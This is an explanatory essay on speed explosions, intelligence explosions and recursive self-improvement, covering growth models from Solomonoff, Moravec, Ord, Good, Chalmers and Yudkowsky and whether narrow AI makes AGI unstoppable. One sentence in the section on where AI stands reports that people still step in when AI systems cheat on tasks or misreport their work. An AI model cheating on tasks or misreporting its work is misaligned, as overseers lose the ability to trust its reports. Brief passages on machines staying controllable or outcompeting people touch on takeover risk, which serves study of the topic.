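# Speed explosion, intelligence explosion, and whether widespread narrow AI makes AGI inevitable

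## Two kinds of explosion and three senses of "inevitable"

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is intellectual work, so an AI system that is good enough at intellectual work can help build its own successor. Two arguments for very rapid progress start from this premise. In a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, machines design faster machines, which then finish the next design sooner. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, AI that does AI research builds better AI researchers, which build better ones again. A third claim, more about society than machines, is that once AI tools for particular jobs are in wide use, nobody can stop the escalation, and AI with the full range of human abilities will follow. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

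### Narrow AI and general AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task well and cannot apply that skill to unrelated tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) remarks that Deep Blue may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else. A practical sign of narrowness, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), is that people usually have to reprogram the system after a small change in context or task before it works well again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

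Definitions of AGI differ considerably. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared four prominent ones in early 2026. Researchers at Google DeepMind ask whether a system matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors list ten cognitive capabilities and compare AI with people on each; GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%. Geoffrey Hinton's definition requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive. For OpenAI, AGI means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A model could meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

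Today's general-purpose models fit neither category neatly. A single model writes software, translates and does advanced mathematics, so it is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. Yet its abilities are very uneven. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), collected the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates real office processes. Wu interprets these results to mean that Astra rivals or beats people where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still fails often where the goal is vague and the process is long.

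OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man defined the term. Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case for the same conclusion in a *Nature* comment, which Erika Johnson summarised for the university. They argue that no person masters every field, so generality cannot require it, and that language models already show the flexible competence we credit to people. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this mistakes high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

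Part of this quarrel is about the word "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts their scale with an older scheme that has only two categories, narrow and general. On a graded scale, Astra is well above Deep Blue and some way below the top, which seems the right description.

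For either explosion, AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI does instead of people, matters more than whether a system is called AGI. Todd notes that AI might be able to do all of that work before it can do most other jobs. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with a system that most definitions would not count as AGI.

### A faster mind and a better mind

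A speed explosion is runaway growth in how fast machines compute, and it could happen without an intelligence explosion. If a competent but unremarkable researcher existed as software, running the program a thousand times faster would fit a year of thought into under nine hours. If the researcher spent those hours designing chips and then ran on them, its speed could keep rising without it ever having an idea that was beyond the original. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. Hutter gives a cleaner example. In a world that consisted only of games of tic-tac-toe, a player with the optimal strategy could become a million times faster without playing any better.

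An intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in what AI can do, can happen without a speed explosion. Suppose an AI researcher chooses its experiments slightly better than its predecessor did, and so produces a successor with better judgement than its own. The successor runs on the same chips at the same speed, and each project still takes six months, but it can solve problems that earlier systems could not solve at all. If the gains grow from each successor to the next, the result is an intelligence explosion. Humans differ from dogs in roughly this way, since we think better than they do but no faster.

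Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the two explosions logically independent for this reason, and stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. In practice the two overlap, because many programs give better answers when they have more time to search. A faster chip can therefore produce a better chess move, and Hutter concedes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The number of AIs can also grow without any of them becoming more intelligent. If a program becomes twice as efficient, for example, its owner can run twice as many copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that many recent models of an "intelligence explosion" in fact describe this growth in the AI workforce, and suggests "labour explosion" as a better name.

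Recent writers on policy tend to define an intelligence explosion by its pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They admit that there is no precise test for one yet.

### Software loops and hardware loops

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. It can happen through two loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the hardware loop, AI improves the design or manufacture of the chips it runs on, which increases compute, the computing power available to train, run and experiment on AI.

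The loops differ most in generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor. A software improvement can feed into the next round almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training phase of a model takes months, and improving the scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model work in steps and use tools) takes seconds. He expects the very short loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else improves, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

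Any of these loops can hit a bottleneck, a step that has not sped up and so limits the pace of the whole loop. If AI cut the time needed to plan a new model to an afternoon but training still took three months, each new model would take at least three months.

Researchers disagree about how far the software loop can go on fixed chips. In 2012 Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible without growing compute, even with better algorithms. Chan and colleagues think the preliminary evidence favours the view that one is possible without it.

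### Four shapes of growth

The arguments about explosions depend on distinctions that are lost when people call anything fast "exponential". The table shows four quantities, each starting at 1.

| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
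| Faster than exponential | doubles, then triples, then quadruples, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Singular | 5 divided by the years left until year 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

Growth is singular if its mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. Singular growth is the slowest of the four for three years, but it reaches 50 a tenth of a year before that date and 500 a hundredth of a year before it.

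The usual model of a feedback loop makes the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached. If A is the level of AI capability, it grows at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and singular when p is above 1, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Each small step in A takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the current rate, and the sum of these times is the time to reach infinity. In the table's last row, the rate is A²/5 and the sum is exactly five years. For exponential growth, the sum increases without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

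Economists add λ, which measures how strongly added research labour raises progress, and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its effective workforce grows in proportion to A, p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. The growth rate of A then rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

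Ord has shown that this formula makes singular growth look easier than it is. It goes straight from exponential to singular growth, omitting the table's third row. It also treats improvement as continuous, but real loops improve in steps. A quantity that rises by a finite amount at each step can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before that date. Generation times of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, would allow this because they add up to two years, but generation times of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on would not, however large the gain at each step, because their sum grows without limit. A loop with a minimum generation time could not reach infinity by a given date either.

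Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a floor. He sketches growth that is faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time, then exponential at machine pace once it reaches the floor, then flat as capability nears some ceiling. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The danger does not depend on the shape of the curve, because even a simple tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

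Whether AI progress is exponential can depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

When people call AGI inevitable, they may mean that it is attainable, in that physics permits it and researchers would find it if research continued. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, generalises this as the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, though he sets no date. He allows that the conjecture could be false, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried,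 or people might be able to develop it but never do so.

They may instead mean that people will build AGI by default, unless something prevents them. Chalmers frames his own argument this way, with the qualification "absent defeaters". His defeaters include disasters, a loss of interest and active prevention, and he grants that nothing internal to AI can rule them out.

Or they may mean that people will build AGI whatever anyone does to stop them. Vinge wrote of superhuman intelligence that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. Hutter made a similar but weaker claim. He thought it might already be too late to avoid runaway progress, and that resisting technology and market forces would be very difficult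 but "not impossible".

If AGI is unstoppable, it is also the default, and if it is the default, it must be attainable. But evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. The human brain is a physical system that does general intellectual work, which is a reason to think AGI is attainable, but not that anyone will pay for the attempt. Heavy investment and strong competition are reasons to think AGI is the default, but they don't show what would happen if governments acted together. Showing that AGI is unstoppable requires evidence about whether states can agree on a ban, detect cheating and keep the ban in force. If the major powers closed their largest AI data centres and kept them closed for a century, AGI could still be attainable, and it could have been the default until they acted, but it would not have been unstoppable.

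In the claim that widespread narrow AI makes AGI inevitable, "inevitable" means unstoppable from the point when narrow AI becomes widespread. Defenders of the claim can grant that people might have prevented AGI earlier, but they hold that the spread of useful tools removes that chance.

### Where AI stands, and what divides the positions

Chan and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Models have also solved open problems in mathematics, as even Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge, though they deny that AGI is here. As of December 2026, people still direct the research and step in when systems cheat on a task or misreport their work. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large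 enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

The positions differ on five questions. Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply? Can better software make up for a shortage of chips, experiments and factories, or do those shortages limit the pace of progress? How much faster has AI research become now that AI does so much of it? Do narrow tools add up to general ability, or does that take a separate effort that people could choose not to make? And could governments and companies stop that effort when anyone can download and run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public?

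## The case that faster computers would design faster computers

The argument for a speed explosion starts from Moore's law, the trend in which the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every few years. Human designers achieved this, and they think at the same speed whatever computer they use. If the designers were programs running on the newest chips, each new chip would speed up the design of the next.

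### Solomonoff's forecast

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) put this idea into equations. The price of computing was then halving about every four years. He imagined machines that could solve problems about as well as a person in several fields, especially computer science. He estimated that computer science had at most several thousand creative people, so ten thousand such machines would roughly match them. He expected that with twice as many researchers, the price would halve every two years instead of every four.

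His model has two rules. Let c be the size of the research community, including machines, where the human community alone equals 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, starting at 1.

- Spending adds artificial researchers: dc/dt = Rx. If R = 1, the yearly budget would buy a second community as large as the human one at the starting price.
- Researchers make computing cheaper: d(ln x)/dt = gc. The constant g is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c stays at 1.

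Together they give dc/dt = R + g(c² − 1)/2. Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so doubling the community quadruples the rate at which it grows, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years with R = 1, about 11 with R = 0.1, and more than 21 with R = 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Hardware equal to ten thousand brains would have cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million forty years later if prices halved every four years. Under his equations, spending another $10 million a year from that point would make research capacity infinite in about 11 years. He did not believe this, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, but he thought research capacity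 would very likely grow a hundredfold over those years. He compared the shock to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all in one year.

These equations don't require any researcher to think faster than a person. A steady budget buys more and more researchers, which is why Chalmers notes that the paper also describes a "population explosion".

### The series that ends after four years

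The version in which the researchers themselves speed up comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites*, a message to a mailing list. Chalmers quotes the line its argument rests on: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year, so once the designers run at double speed, two subjective years take one calendar year.

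So the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. The first n doublings take 4 − 4/2ⁿ years in total, which is always less than four. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster and two minutes remain.

Moore's law could depend on calendar time or on researchers' thinking time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, points out that the historical record fits both, because the two have always passed at the same rate for human engineers. He prefers thinking time because researchers' work, rather than the passage of time itself, produces better chips. That seems right but incomplete, because better chips also depend on factories and tests, which run at their own pace.

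The four-year total depends on three assumptions. AI must supply all the design labour, because any part left to people stays at human speed. Design must be the only delay, so manufacturing has to take no time or speed up along with the designers. And doublings must never get harder.

This result depends on the last assumption, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes 50% more work than the one before, designers who are twice as fast each time finish it in three-quarters of the time the last one took. The series still ends, but after eight years. If the work doubles each time, it cancels the gain in speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the designing. If the work triples, each doubling takes longer than the last. Solomonoff saw this difficulty. Costs had kept falling only because engineers moved to radically new technologies,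 from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted to relying on faith for technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

A temporary obstacle would matter much less than steadily rising difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines chip progress stopping for ten years until someone finds a breakthrough. If thinking were all it took, designers running a thousand times faster than people would get through those ten years in under four days. He adds that the designers would also need robots and sensors that sped up, and that these would limit progress if they lagged behind.

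He calls this scenario unrealistic, and less interesting than one in which minds become more intelligent. Chalmers reports that the 1996 essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021, is now labeled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends. The pure speed explosion has therefore lost its best-known advocate. Its mathematics is still useful for thinking about any feedback loop in which each cycle is shorter than the last.

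### How much faster each generation must be

The series can end even if each generation of machines is less than twice as fast as the last. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how far the requirement that speed double could be relaxed. He assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. At first he also assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, which gives a singularity. He then judged this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential, with no singularity. When he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, he was surprised to find a singularity again. Speed could grow this way if the power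 of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

Ord restates the result in terms of machine generations. Suppose that the first design takes two years and that design time is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing the work. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, and their total grows without limit. Speed still grows exponentially, reaching a thousand times that of the first generation after about 15 years and a million times after about 29. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the design times are 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ and so on, and the entire infinite series takes about 3.3 years.

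The dividing line is very close to the slower case. The nth generation has to be faster than the first by a factor greater than n × log n × log(log n), continued with further nested logarithms. For the millionth generation, those three terms multiply to about 36 million, whereas n² is a trillion. Moravec (2003) found this pattern in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* by solving a series of growth equations. When x starts at 1 and grows at the rate xᵖ, the singularity comes at time 1 if p = 2, but not until time 100 if p = 1.01. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), its exponent grows exponentially, but x never becomes infinite. If the rate is x(1 + log x)², x again becomes infinite in a finite time.

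According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the double exponential more plausible because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power, since returns diminish and coordinating more and more computers wastes effort. A reply in the exchange added that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

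### Why the loop has to get shorter

Solomonoff and Moravec treated improvement as continuous. For loops that improve in steps, Ord proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip around the loop and ΔAₙ the gain in capability it brings. Capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both the sum of all the Tₙ is finite and the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

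A loop of fixed length can never reach infinite capability in a finite time, however large the finite gain from each trip. Suppose each trip takes exactly a year and replaces the capability level A with 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, the yearly levels are 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with nearly 20,000 digits. But even a million years allows only a million trips, and each trip turns one finite number into another, so the level on any date is finite.

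Even tiny gains can add up without limit in a finite time if generations shorten fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and gains shrink as 1/n. If the first generation takes a year, infinitely many fit into just over a century, and their total gain is infinite. In an example from Chalmers, each machine builds a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations fit into four years, so intelligence would become infinite along with speed.

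A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose a loop always takes one year but multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The average doubling time is 12 months, then 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, halving each time as in Yudkowsky's series. But the loop never gets shorter, so there is no singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. That would help, though he warns that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will be singular, because the conditions concern the whole future of the loop.

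Growth could still be very fast even if generation times have a minimum, as Ord expects. Suppose successive cycles take 24, 12 and 6 months, every later cycle takes 3 months, and each cycle doubles computing speed. The table compares this with cycles that always take 24 months and cycles whose length keeps halving forever. In all three cases, speed rises only at the end of a cycle.

| Months elapsed | Always 24 months | Halving, with a 3-month floor | Halving for ever |
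|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | 32 | infinite |
| 60 | 4 | 512 | – |
| 72 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

With the floor, speed grows exponentially after month 45, doubling four times a year. It never becomes infinite, but after six years the machines are about a thousand times faster than they would be with 24-month cycles.

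The example follows the phases of an explosion that Ord sketches. The 24-month cycles resemble his phase 0, in which people do all the research. Phase 1, in which AI shortens the loop, lasts until month 45, and phase 2, exponential growth at a machine's pace, covers the rest of the table. Growth ends in phase 3, which might happen because of the limits of silicon or a lack of training data. Growth in phase 2 is steadily exponential only if each trip around the loop raises capability by a constant proportion. If each trip added only a constant amount, growth would become linear.

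### What people would see, and what would not change

Hutter asks who would notice the explosion if the designers belonged to a simulated society running on the accelerating chips. If the chips sped up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, life inside would feel the same as before. The inhabitants could detect the change only by observing the physical world, where everything would seem to slow down. People there would seem slower to them, but no less intelligent.

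People outside the society would first see factories building computers to its inhabitants' blueprints. The next stage would depend on where the extra computing power came from. If the society turned a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers, Hutter thinks outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and the activity might look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. If the society instead turned more and more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with it for resources, and he expects they would lose.

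The members of this society need not have become more intelligent. Hutter separates the speed of a thinker from the speed of its surroundings. Speeding up only the thinker gives it more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also makes the wait for new observations feel longer. A designer running a thousand times faster than a person would wait what felt like 19 years for a one-week laboratory test. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information, however long they think. He also sees no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions, so using the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead of speeding them up would not clearly help either.

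Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, points out that the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen linearly for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, we cannot tell from this comparison whether extra speed brings poor returns in skill.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum, as it does in simple games. If people were already close to it, they could understand everything in a sped-up society by watching recordings of it at a slow enough speed. He thinks we are unlikely to be that close. Even if we were, speed alone would matter a great deal. A company whose competent but ordinary engineers did a century of work every year would get far ahead of its rivals, and governments would have little time to react to what it made.

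### Whether narrow design tools could start the loop

The speed loop depends on designing computers quickly, which doesn't require any knowledge of law or medicine. Could narrow tools, each good at one part of chip design, start the loop?

Chip engineers already use powerful computers, and some people concluded from this that Moore's law was self-reinforcing. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about engineers at the chipmaker Intel. He guessed that the time per doubling would change by only about a month, from eighteen months to nineteen if the engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or to seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster.

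A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without powerful computers for simulation. Yudkowsky answered that clusters of old machines could do most of that work, though perhaps not simulate the physics of new chip technologies. His figures are weak evidence because, as he acknowledged, he had no data from Intel. His distinction between one-time and compounding improvements is more convincing. A tool that gives its users a single improvement is like a bond whose interest the owner spends, whereas an explosion requires reinvesting every gain.

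In his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that tools do improve one another in loops, but that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly.

If narrow tools did 90% of the work in a 24-month design cycle and sped up with every new chip, the cycle could shrink towards 2.4 months but no further, because people would still need that long to do the other 10%. If people did only 1%, the minimum would be about a week. Narrow tools could therefore start the loop and make the cycle much shorter, but the human work would eventually stop the explosion. That work would probably include the hardest steps, such as inventing the successor to a technology that has reached its limits. For example, a program that only found better ways to arrange vacuum tubes would not have invented the transistor.

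For the loop to continue, AI would have to cover all of computer engineering, which is far more than one narrow tool does but far less than AGI. Solomonoff set the requirement at about that level, with human-level problem solving in several fields, starting with mathematics and science. A large Japanese project was then trying to get there by combining many expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' knowledge of one field. Solomonoff doubted that this would work, arguing that expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, while much of the most interesting human thinking is unconscious. His objection is weaker against systems that learn from data, since nobody has to write down the reasoning for them.

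An AI that mastered only computer engineering could drive a speed explosion without being AGI, and running it faster would not make it AGI. But the chips it designed would be available to everyone who trains other kinds of AI, including people trying to build AGI.

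## The case for self-improving AI research

A speed explosion needs designers who work faster, while an intelligence explosion needs designers who get better at designing. The standard argument for an intelligence explosion is a single paragraph by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers.

### Good's argument

The idea dates back to at least the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, lists Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Eight years later, in an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to work designing a better one. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim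 of serving people.

The famous version followed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It consists of a definition, two premises and two conclusions:

- An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
- People will build such a machine. Good expected one before 2000.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
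- The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
- People would therefore never need to invent anything again, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers, like many writers, leaves out that last condition when he quotes the passage. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, gives it in full.

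The premise about design is hard to dispute, because a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work must beat them at designing machines. The step to an explosion is harder to justify, because a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers closes this gap by arguing that if people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any of theirs, including itself. Its successor can do the same.

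Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but not that the steps would stay large. He also compares his machine with individual people, whereas thousands of people build a modern AI system. A machine that was better at design than any one of them might still be worse than all of them together. Later versions of the argument address this problem by assuming that many copies of the machine are running.

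### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which step fails. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues in three steps:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
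3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step holds only if no defeater, such as a disaster or a ban, intervenes. He chose cautious timescales: "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

He gives two arguments for the first step. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether such a system would be conscious.

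The second step requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Language models support his view. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. Having children is not an extendible method, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't one either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

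A system that learned only by copying people might stop near the human level. Chan and colleagues describe a way for models to pass that limit in mathematics and coding, where recent models attempt problems themselves and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method works best where a computer can check answers quickly, as it can in much of AI research.

The argument depends most on its third step, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the latest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.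 Machines build better machines in both cases, so we cannot tell from Good's premises alone which one to expect.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but a single comparison does not show whether the tenth generation of designers would gain as much as the first. The philosopher David Thorstad later made this kind of growth assumption a main target of his objections.

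The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured, just as the growth of chess programs depended on the scale used. Chalmers therefore accepts only measures that roughly agree with intuition.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself and is linked to other abilities people care about. Programming would amplify itself if better programmers could write programs that were even better at programming. This version suits today's AI better because models' abilities are so uneven. If skill at AI research grew explosively but had little to do with skill at medicine or diplomacy, the explosion would matter less. Chalmers replies that the link can be indirect, since an AI that is good at building AI might be hopeless at medicine but able to build another system that is good at it.

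He groups the possible obstacles into three kinds:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink. He considers shrinking gains the most serious of these.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that explodes might have little connection with anything else of interest.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** Defeaters, which also include a shortage of resources, might stop people or machines that could have continued.

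Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will choose not to continue the process, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will stop it.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute over the proportionality thesis as one about the size of a return on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking.

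He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes.

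The reactor's output grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio without the late ones, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. How much each round returns is therefore a separate question from how long the round takes. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be like the reactor with its late neutrons, while one that could rewrite its own software or obtain more existing computers would not have to wait.

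Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He uses the ratio to sort three views of the future.

In the "intelligence fizzle", the return is well below one. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If improvement grew only as the logarithm of the work, a million units of work would yield about 14 units, and adding those 14 to the next round would change almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than a single copy.

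In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, the return is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up slowly enough that people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to double somewhere between every month and every year.

In the "intelligence explosion", the return is far above one and the rounds are short. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking did not need exponentially more effort. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about AI, because engineers do not search for designs the way natural selection does.

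His other argument is better. People have reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in almost everything except their own brains, whose size, speed and basic workings they could not change. An AI could change these features of itself. Past economic growth therefore sets no upper limit on how fast such a system could improve, although the returns from doing so might not be high.

Yudkowsky asked each side to write down the return curve it believed in, so that others could test it against history. Economists have tried to do this for AI software by estimating the returns to research effort.

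### When a machine takes a research job

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) say the explosion would start when an AGI that understands its own design well enough to improve it begins doing AGI research. An AGI that could only run a household would not be enough, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit the research.

Loosemore and Goertzel count a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level as an explosion. At 1,000 times, a thousand years of scientific progress might take one year, if experiments could keep up. They would even call a century-long rise an explosion of sorts, so their claim is much weaker than the one Chan and colleagues consider.

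Their case centres on copying. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next generation has to start again. Once a single AGI has become an expert, its owners can copy it as often as their hardware allows and have a community of experts at once. Copying also fills the gap in Good's argument, because the machine no longer has to outdo a whole research field alone.

Most of the essay answers possible obstacles, many of them from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

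- **Money.** Companies and governments would pour funds into a working AGI, partly out of fear that a rival would get there first.
- **Experiments.** Laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is slow. More scientists would also find faster ways to experiment.
- **Complicated software.** An AGI that could not improve its own code could move to faster hardware instead.
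- **Scarce hardware.** If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, its owners could make few copies at first, but falling costs would later remove the limit.
- **Slow signals.** Signals between neurons are so slow that electronics could speed up a brain-like design a thousandfold before bandwidth or the speed of light mattered.
- **Quantum computing.** No evidence suggests that human thought needs it, and if it did, the explosion would only have to wait for quantum computers.

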